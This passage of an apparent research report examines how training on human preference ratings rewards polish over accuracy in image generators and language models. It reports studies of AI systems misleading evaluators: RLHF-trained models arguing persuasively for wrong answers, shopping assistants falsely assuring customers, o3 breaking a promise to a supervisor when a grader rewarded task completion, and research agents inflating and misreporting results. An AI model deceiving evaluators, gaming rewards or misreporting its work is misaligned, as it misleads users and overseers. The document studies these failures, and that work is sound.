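| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

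With 202 pairs, guessing would usually be right 43% to 57% of the time. HPSv2's 53% therefore suggests that these faults barely affect its scores, while Aesthetic Score and MANIQA slightly favor the faulty images. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, since a detector can recognize a warped racket as a racket. Under a method such as GRPO, images with equal scores receive equal reinforcement, so a tie does not train the model to draw the racket correctly.

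People could see the faults that HPSv2 missed, which points to an error in the learned score. But the people who labelled these pairs were looking for faults, whereas HPSv2's raters ranked images largely by appeal, and some may have noticed a bent racket and still preferred the more colourful picture. Hong and colleagues did not ask people which of the trained models' images they liked, so their experiment can't fully separate an error in the score from the raters' own preferences.

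### Adding a reward against artifacts

Hong and colleagues built an additional reward, ArtifactReward, to penalize these faults. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The researchers left the vision-language model unchanged and improved its prompt instead. An automatic procedure found images that the model misjudged with the current prompt, wrote new prompts in response, and kept the ones that sorted the labelled images best. This took only about 200 labelled images. One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on 2, for an accuracy of 80%.

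The researchers then trained Janus-Pro with and without ArtifactReward and tested both versions on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o scored each image for consistency with the prompt's meaning, for realism and for aesthetics.

| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
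|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Trained on HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Trained on HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on human preference alone improved aesthetics in both models, but realism improved only in the smaller model and fell in the larger one. The smaller model's images may have had gross faults that raters also disliked, so that removing them improved both realism and aesthetics. The larger model may have had fewer such faults to remove, which made stronger colour the easier way to raise the score. Two models are too few to establish this pattern, but it fits the theoretical result that rewarding polish helps only as long as polish and accuracy increase together.

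ArtifactReward improved realism in both models under all five reward combinations tested. It lowered aesthetic scores whenever the reward included HPSv2, but otherwise they rose or barely changed. The drop therefore mostly reversed part of the gain from HPSv2, and the images still scored above those of the untrained model.

All the WISE scores came from GPT-4o, so they don't show whether people would find the images more realistic. ArtifactReward is a learned score that is wrong on about one pair in five, and longer training might lead a generator to exploit those errors.

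### Changes to the people in images

Optimizing a reward can also change who appears in an image. Abdel Magid and colleagues studied this by adjusting each image's starting noise to raise the reward, as Mannering and colleagues did with faces, and left the generators' weights unchanged.

The researchers used prompts that specified no race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". For each prompt, they first searched for noise that produced a person from a particular group, for example an Asian woman. They then optimized the image to score higher on a reward model and classified the person again.

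Among images that started with a non-White person, 89.2% showed a person classified as White after optimization for HPSv2. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images of White people overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men. When the researchers minimized the reward instead, most non-White people remained non-White, so the drift depended on the reward and not simply on changing the noise.

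The prompts didn't specify a group, so the new images were no less faithful to them, and there was no real doctor to misrepresent. The method would reduce fidelity if someone used it to enhance a picture of a real person, as the farmer did, or expected a set of images to reflect the people who actually do a job.

The reward models tended to score a face higher when its gender matched that of most workers in the occupation. Optimizing images for these scores can exaggerate the majority's share. If 60% of the people in an occupation are men, an accurate set of images would show about 40% women, but a search that raises each image's score separately can produce a set in which nearly all the images show men. The amplification calculation gives the same result for training with a weak KL penalty.

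In a separate test, the prompts did specify race and gender, and the researchers looked for sexual content. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased, 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Prompts such as one for a woman holding a cellphone included nothing to explain either change.

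These biases could come from raters, from the images they compared or from the models' earlier training. HPSv2 started from CLIP but shifted far more of the people in images towards White than CLIP did, which suggests that preference training strengthened an existing tendency. But nobody asked people to choose between the images before and after optimization, so the experiment doesn't show that raters wanted the changes. The classifier relied on CLIP's image features, so it may have responded to changes in lighting or style as well as in the face.

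### Wrong answers that win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment for text and code, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge the trained model's outputs to test whether training on a standard kind of reward makes errors harder for evaluators to spot.

The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average). Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

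The researchers trained the reading model on two rewards in separate runs. One reward came from a model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they designed the programming reward to imitate evaluators. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness.

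Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers with a three-minute limit and could refer to the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
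|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval, the share of all outputs that evaluators considered correct, rose in all three runs while actual correctness barely improved. In the first run, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, worse than chance.

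The evaluators had not become careless. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model produced more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for its wrong answers. The untrained model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one option to supporting the other, which revealed the error. Training made the arguments more fluent and orderly but not more accurate, which is what this report means by polish.

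The programs, by contrast, had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training. This made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the untrained model's faulty program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear organization made the error easy for the evaluator to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's own. Optimizing for approval can therefore make code less polished if the reward depends on passing a few checks.

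In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions per task, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than under the original rewards. The model's arguments for its reading answers were often unconvincing, and evaluators were unsure about more of the answers. For programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

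The control run suggests that the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors more persuasive. It also shows that accuracy can improve with little or no gain in approval, so a developer who chose between these models by approval could pick the less accurate one.

### Problems with the reading experiment

Later work cast doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

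The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could depend only on how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model based on Arena votes. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full story.

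The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check a long document. That is a reasonable argument for showing the reward model only part of the evidence, but a weaker one for hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, since a developer who wanted correct answers would normally provide the full text.

The finding that these models misled people still stands, but the criticism changes the explanation. The reading experiment shows what happens when a model lacks the facts and its reward doesn't depend on having them. It gives much less reason to expect the same from a model that can find the right answer, because answering correctly may be the easiest way for that model to earn the reward.

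Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their 72% accuracy leaves 28% of answers wrong, and nobody has measured whether training made those answers more convincing. In the programming experiment, roughly 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit. Outputs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. These limits make the programming results less certain too, although the criticism from Chandna and colleagues affects them less.

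### Misleading claims from a model that has the facts

A different experiment did give the model the relevant facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants built on small Llama models, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant has information that confirms the cheapest product has the feature, confirms it doesn't, or leaves the question open.

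| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

These figures are for Llama 3 8B. The trained assistant gave the welcome answer in most cases, whatever information it had. The researchers estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less likely to report the truth, but no more confused about it.

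This result supports the theory of partial observability more directly than the reading experiment does. The customer can't see the feature, so a false assurance is as satisfying at the time as a true one. Even a reward model that predicted satisfaction perfectly would reward the false assurance, so the problem is what the rating measures.

The experiment is an extreme case because the training aimed at immediate satisfaction. A language model classified the assistant's claims and could have made mistakes, though a claim that a product has a feature is fairly easy to recognize.

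### The style of trained models

Training also changes how models write when factual accuracy isn't at issue. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their released, post-trained versions. Post-training covers every stage of training after the base model, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences. Both versions continued the same openings of essays, news articles, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The researchers kept only continuations close in length to the human original.

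Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. The post-trained models also reused fewer and shorter word sequences from a large collection of mostly human text. Detectors therefore respond largely to habits that models acquire in post-training, rather than to machine authorship itself.

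Part of the gap comes from the prompts, because the post-trained models received instructions in a chat format and the base models received plain text. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same plain text, post-training still raised Pangram's detection rate by 31 to 90 percentage points.

To find this style inside a model, Anand and colleagues averaged the internal activations of each version while it wrote and subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction, v. During writing, they removed the part of each activation x that lay along this direction:

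new x = x − (x · v) v

Pangram's detection rate fell by at least 73 points in seven of 11 models, but by only about 6 points in two others. Removing random directions barely changed the rate. The edited text was often plainer. For example, one model described a storm as "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds", while its edited version wrote that the rain came down hard.

The edited text also scored somewhat lower for fluency and relevance, and was sometimes ungrammatical. The direction therefore affects useful skills as well as ornament. The researchers did not compare the accuracy of the two versions, so their results cover only style and resemblance to human writing.

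The results also do not show that ratings created the style. In the Tulu 3 family, it was already common before any preference training, since removing the direction after supervised fine-tuning lowered Pangram's detection rate for college essays by 51 points. Pangram still flagged 99% of the final model's text, but a single direction no longer accounted for the style. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may themselves reflect a taste for polish, because people or models wrote and selected them. Separating these causes would require training the same base model with and without each stage.

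### Later training and the grader's wishes

Besides fixed habits, a model may learn from training to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its information about the grader. A reward-seeking model could change its style, including how polished its outputs are, whenever it received new information about a grader's taste.

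The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred, for instance, double quotation marks in code, and users preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that mentioned neither preference.

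If p is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = log-odds of p when the grader prefers them − log-odds of p when users prefer them

where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the two parties against each other matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

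The researchers repeated this for three features of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during o3's training. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had just learned the documents better.

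They also tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other set reversed the roles.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
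|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern. Training on the documents usually made the model more honest overall, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

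Højmark and colleagues checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests but often failed on the version trained to please users. They also applied it to another version that had learned to cheat on tests through different training. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

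The experiment suggests that honest behaviour late in training can depend on what a model has learned about its grader. It doesn't show that training on human ratings makes a model seek polish, because these documents described an automatic code grader and the coding styles were deliberately neutral.

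## Observations of leaderboards and products in use

Companies rarely publish controlled comparisons of the models they sell. Outsiders can study a finished product, its place on a leaderboard and the developer's account of how it was made, but what they observe usually has several possible causes. No developer in the cases below changed only the ratings, so no case fully isolates raters' preferences as the cause, though some come closer than others.

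### The "AI look"

Many generated images have waxy skin, heavily blurred backgrounds and bright, saturated colour, which users call the "AI look". On 31 July 2025, Krea, which makes image-generation tools, and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, released a model meant to avoid this look, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, called oversaturated textures a known issue in image generation and described the model as "opinionated".

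With the release, Krea published its own explanation of the AI look. The company argued that developers had focused on whether a model could follow difficult prompts, such as one for a horse riding an astronaut, and had neglected how the pictures looked. The standard benchmarks count objects and check their positions, so a waxy face doesn't lower a model's score.

Krea also blamed the filters that developers use to choose training images. A common one, LAION Aesthetics, is a model that predicts how highly people would rate an image's appearance. Krea found that it strongly favoured pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. Such a filter can pass raters' tastes to a generator before anyone compares the generator's outputs.

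According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of Krea's post, many aesthetic scorers are versions of CLIP that process images at only 224 by 224 pixels. At that resolution, a face a tenth as wide as the picture is about 22 pixels across. Pores and fine wrinkles don't show up at that size, so they can't raise the image's score.

Krea's most interesting claim is that averaging many tastes produces a compromise that pleases nobody. Its example was one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. The Bradley–Terry model shows when this would happen. Suppose the two users give these scores to three styles:

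| Style | Fashion enthusiast | Minimalist |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion photography | 3 | 0 |
| Minimalist drawing | 0 | 3 |
| Glossy compromise | 2 | 2 |

The compromise is neither rater's first choice, but against fashion photography it wins 27% of the enthusiast's votes and 88% of the minimalist's, or 57.5% overall. It does equally well against minimalist drawing. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would therefore score the compromise 0.30 higher than either alternative. If the generator starts by producing all three styles equally often, training with β = 0.1 raises the compromise's share to 91%.

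The result depends on the compromise being a close second for both users. If each gave it a score of 1, it would win only 42.5% of votes against either alternative, and training would favour the two specialized styles. Averaging therefore favours a style that most people find acceptable. Krea's claim that glossy images are such a style is plausible, but the company published no per-user ratings to support it.

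To make FLUX.1 Krea, Krea started from a version of FLUX that had not had the usual later training. The summary of Krea's post describes this version as free of the AI look and able to produce very varied images. Krea then trained it on hand-picked images, including some made by an earlier Krea model, and on preferences from annotators who knew the model's weaknesses. Krea deliberately collected preferences that reflected one artistic direction. This took fewer than a million examples.

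The result suggests that the AI look is avoidable and that later training strongly affects it. It doesn't show that raters' preferences cause the look, because Krea changed the example images, the annotators and the training method at the same time. Black Forest Labs also reported that people liked the new model about as much as its closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. If so, raters don't always penalize images with less gloss. But the announcement gives no prompts, number of raters or win rates, and it comes from a company promoting its own product.

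All of this concerns realism, and neither company tested whether its model depicted a particular person or place more accurately. For example, FLUX.1 Krea might give the farmer realistic pores but omit her scar.

### Krea's position a year later

In the 2026 *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues wrote that many image generators had settled on a narrow range of default styles as developers pursued reliability. They wanted their new models to help users explore many styles instead of offering one polished default.

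Much of their effort went into the training images. They argued that automatic quality filters can reject a photograph for blur that was an artistic choice. They used the filters' scores only to remove extremely poor images, and did not show the model high-scoring images more often. They also kept AI-generated images out of pretraining because they found that even a small proportion biased the model's outputs.

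Krea 2 complicates the idea that raters cause oversaturation. Lee and colleagues reported that high saturation and texture problems were common in its earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training), and that fine-tuning on a small set of highly aesthetic images helped to fix them. This was before any preference training, so preference training on Krea 2's own outputs can't have caused the problems. In this case, a preference for attractive images apparently made the colours more natural.

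Preference training caused a different problem in Krea's model. Direct preference optimization teaches a model to widen the gap between the probabilities of a preferred image and a rejected one. Krea's model often did this by making both images less likely, with the rejected one's probability falling faster. It then drifted away from the range of images it had learned in pretraining and produced fine-grained visual artifacts. The researchers attributed these artifacts to the optimization method, an explanation that holds whether or not raters liked them.

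The main reward in Krea 2's final reinforcement learning stage comes from a general aesthetic model trained on pairwise preferences with a Bradley–Terry loss. Other rewards cover prompt faithfulness, lettering and structural faults. When the researchers optimized only for aesthetics and prompt faithfulness, the model could produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General-purpose vision-language models often missed these faults, which people could easily see.

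The strongest evidence in the report concerns Krea's prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the image generator. Training rewarded image quality, faithfulness to the original request and variety. When the researchers reduced the weight on variety too far, the images quickly became less varied. They warned that such a system can learn a single safe, high-scoring style, especially when image rewards dominate.

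This is close to a controlled comparison, since the main change was the weight on variety. It shows that pursuing the other rewards can narrow a product's style, but not that raters wanted a single style, because maximizing any average reward can have the same effect, as the theory of mode collapse explains.

Lee and colleagues also reported that Krea 2 was among the top ten models on Artificial Analysis's image-generation leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes. Even a company that rejects a single polished default has a commercial reason to do well with voters who compare images in pairs. Rater preference is consistent with the AI look and probably contributes to it, but filters, training images and optimization methods contribute too, and nobody has measured their relative importance.

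### A chatbot tuned for votes

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is a clearer example of a developer tailoring a model to raters' preferences. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for Maverick, one of the new models, which placed it second on the leaderboard. But the rated version was an experimental one that Meta had optimized for conversation, not the one developers could download. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis.

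LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model optimized for human preference. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when it entered the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. Choosing the top variant can inflate a result, because even if all 27 were equally good, the best measured rating would be about two standard errors too high on average by chance.

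The gap between the two versions is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. Both were Maverick models from the same developer, and the one tuned to please voters did far better with them. The experimental version also dropped a few places when LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, which suggests that style accounted for part of its lead.

There is documentation that Meta optimized the experimental version for preference, but none that this reduced its fidelity. Meta did not publish the differences in training or compare the accuracy of the two versions' answers, so the experimental version may have been friendlier and equally accurate. The leaderboard was still misleading for anyone choosing a model, because the rating was for a version they couldn't download.

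### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can become tidier by dropping the limits on a finding. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than those in the originals. For example, "the treatment was effective in these patients" might become "the treatment is effective".

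Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by people. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones.

A rater could easily miss this failure of fidelity, because the shorter sentence reads better and only someone who checks the original will notice the missing limit. The laboratory director would face the same problem if two of eleven runs succeeded and the summary said simply that the method works.

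Rater preference is consistent with these results, but whether it caused them hasn't been tested. Peters and Chin-Yee studied finished models and did not train any with different ratings. Models may have learned to write broad statements in the present tense from press releases and textbooks, where such statements are common. A request for a short summary also pushes models to cut qualifications. Newer models tended to do worse, which is consistent with more preference training, but they differ from older models in many other ways. All ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones.

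### Simulated users who are too easy to help

Developers often test an assistant by having another model play the customer. The simulated customer should behave like a real one, who makes typing errors, asks for things vaguely and changes their mind, but language models tend to produce a more orderly customer.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared assistant models prompted to act as users with models trained to predict what real users write. The models that were better assistants simulated users less well. In conversations about coding and mathematics, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a trained user model replaced a prompted assistant as the user. The trained model was more realistic, and it was harder to help because it expressed its needs less neatly.

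*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with people on customer-service tasks. It found that the simulated users were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and too rarely frustrated or ambiguous. Tests that use them can therefore overstate how well an assistant will handle real users.

These models have probably learned to be clear and helpful, and keep those habits when playing somebody else. Ratings and the example conversations that developers use for fine-tuning probably both reinforce the habits. Neither comparison separates these stages of training, so again the evidence is consistent with rater preference as a cause but doesn't establish it. Realism also has to be defined for each use, since a reply that would earn an assistant high marks for clarity can be a poor imitation of a hurried customer.

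### Web pages and office documents

On WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for web programming, two models build a page from the same request and visitors vote on the results. Voters can click through the rendered pages, which tells them more than reading an explanation would. But a fault in the code affects the vote only if voters see it during a short visit. A form that looks excellent may discard unusual entries or fail when hundreds of people use it at once.

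These votes measure whether people like a page and whether the few things they try on it work. This matches the conditions for deceptive inflation, in which hidden failures look like successes. The votes don't show how often attractive pages have bad code behind them, or whether a model trained on the votes would write worse code. An evaluator would have to test the code behind winning and losing pages to find out.

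OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) used more careful raters. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared documents, slides, spreadsheets and other work by models with work by people in the same occupation, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the highest-ranked model, won or tied slightly less than half of its comparisons, and GPT-5 won or tied about 40%.

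The researchers found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, including document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude had the better overall result. This suggests that raters may favor polish over accuracy, but the two models differed in many ways, and a higher average doesn't mean that experts knowingly chose an attractive document with wrong figures.

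A further test gives more direct evidence. The researchers prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect the layout before submitting them. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. But the prompt also included instructions to check that the work was correct and to avoid unnecessary length, so better formatting may explain only part of the gain.

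The experts were also right to care about some of these faults, since a black square can cover a number that the reader needs. GDPval shows that presentation matters to professional raters, but it evaluated finished models, so it can't show that such ratings made the models favour presentation over accuracy.

### Research reports that oversell

Newer models can carry out long research projects, which gives them more opportunity to present weak results well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen.

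Neither method came close to the human one. Under a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gains, but it also slowed down training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the task's rules, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable's method produced no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. If chance variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five identical runs will be about 1.2 points above the true average, and the best of ten about 1.5 points. Transcripts showed that both models recognized the problem and continued anyway. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and for some measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all.

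The write-ups also described in detail new methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye noted that this wasn't directly untrue. The laboratory director's summary has the same fault. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also showed the problem, basing its method on the human one without saying so.

Owen and Bye thought the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, though they could not tell how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The score the models were trying to raise came from a performance measure, not a person's opinion of the write-up. A preference for confident, novel-sounding research could have encouraged the overselling during earlier training, but the test provides no evidence either way.

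Epoch also tried models on its own everyday work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect a mistake in the setup.

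In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. This was an exception to the usual pattern, in which models produce the more polished work. Polish in the form of a clear layout can also help readers understand the data.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard expected of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the grading criteria, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

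This last result is about models as raters. A developer who used such a model to judge research could end up rewarding the model's own habits over higher quality, and training would then strengthen those habits. A more capable judge may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own work and could make it worse.

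A preference for polish is only one possible cause of this bias. A model's own wording may be more predictable to it, or the model may miss a fault when judging for the same reason it made the mistake when writing. Epoch's result shows a bias that could distort future training, but it doesn't show what causes it.

### Should polish be the default?

In some of these cases, the raters made no mistake. People may choose a smooth portrait or a well-formatted report because they want it, and a developer who overrides their choice is substituting a different taste. Most requests leave much unstated, so a model has to make assumptions about lighting, tone and layout, and it is reasonable to assume what most people would choose.

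The example of the fashion enthusiast and the minimalist supports this argument. If a developer can offer only one style, the compromise scores 2 with each user, for a total of 4, while either specialized style scores 3 with one user and 0 with the other. A bland default can therefore be the best single choice for a varied group. Users with stronger views can ask for something else, provided the model follows their request.

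Polish also has practical value. Clear headings help readers find what they need, and a simple chart is easier to read than a crowded one. Portrait photographers have long chosen flattering light. In fiction, a preference for polish is harmless. A developer who added blemishes to every face to make faces look more authentic would also be imposing a style.

This is a good argument for a default, but it applies only to what the user hasn't specified. Once someone asks for harsh light, an angry face or a plain list of results, the average user's taste is no longer relevant. In those cases, HPSv3's bias toward clean, cheerful images is a fault, even if its scores predict most people's choices well.

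A preference for polish also can't justify misstating a fact, because people can only choose a tradeoff they know about. The laboratory director liked the clearer summary, but he never agreed to leave out the nine failed runs because he didn't know they were missing. People who didn't choose the output may also rely on it. The patients whose records disappeared had no say in the clinic manager's decision to approve a clean screen.

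Most text and code can be accurate with little loss of polish. A well-written summary can say in its first sentence that nine of eleven runs failed, and a clean screen can show how many records the program couldn't read. Portraits are harder because the person's appearance is the fact to get right. If the farmer asks for a flattering picture, smoothing her skin is part of the request. If she asks only for a better photograph, the model can improve the light and focus, but it should leave the scar on her chin unless she asks to remove it.

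## Experiments that remove polish bias from ratings

Developers who train on preferences can try to remove polish bias by collecting ratings differently, adjusting the votes afterwards or altering the reward model. Most of these methods improve what their experiments directly measure, but few experiments have checked whether a model trained on the corrected ratings becomes more accurate.

### Asking raters better questions

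People who have to give a rating will give one even if they have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) looked for such ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with a friendly offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

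It is unclear how common this is. The researchers found 136 pairs of closely matching prompts where the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points, but the replies were also the same in only 65 of them. In the other 71, the replies differed, so the person may have had good reason to give them different scores.

The paper recommends several changes to the rating task. Raters could score accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, or follow an explicit rule to put accuracy ahead of fluency. They should have enough time and an option to say they can't judge. Experts could review technical material to find items that other raters don't know enough to assess. Showing raters some items twice would expose those who answer at random, and repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would cost about $250.

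A rater who steadily prefers polish would pass that last check because the preference is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing. They leave open whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency would produce a better reward model.

An "unsure" option helps only if raters recognize when they can't judge. Suppose 100 people compare an accurate summary with a more polished, inaccurate one. Twenty know the facts and choose the accurate summary, while 65% of the other 80 choose the polished one. The polished summary wins by 52 votes to 48. If half of the uninformed raters choose "unsure" and the rest split as before, the accurate summary wins by 34 to 26. But if they all believe they can judge, the option changes nothing. The programmers who overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers would have had no reason to choose "unsure".

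Asking raters to judge each quality separately has a similar limit. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Giving each quality its own Elo rating significantly improved the evaluations by model judges, particularly for factual accuracy, but not those by crowd workers. A person who hasn't noticed an error will still give the answer a good mark for accuracy. Asking people about fidelity instead of appeal weakened their bias towards attractive faces but didn't remove it.

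### Adjusting the votes for style

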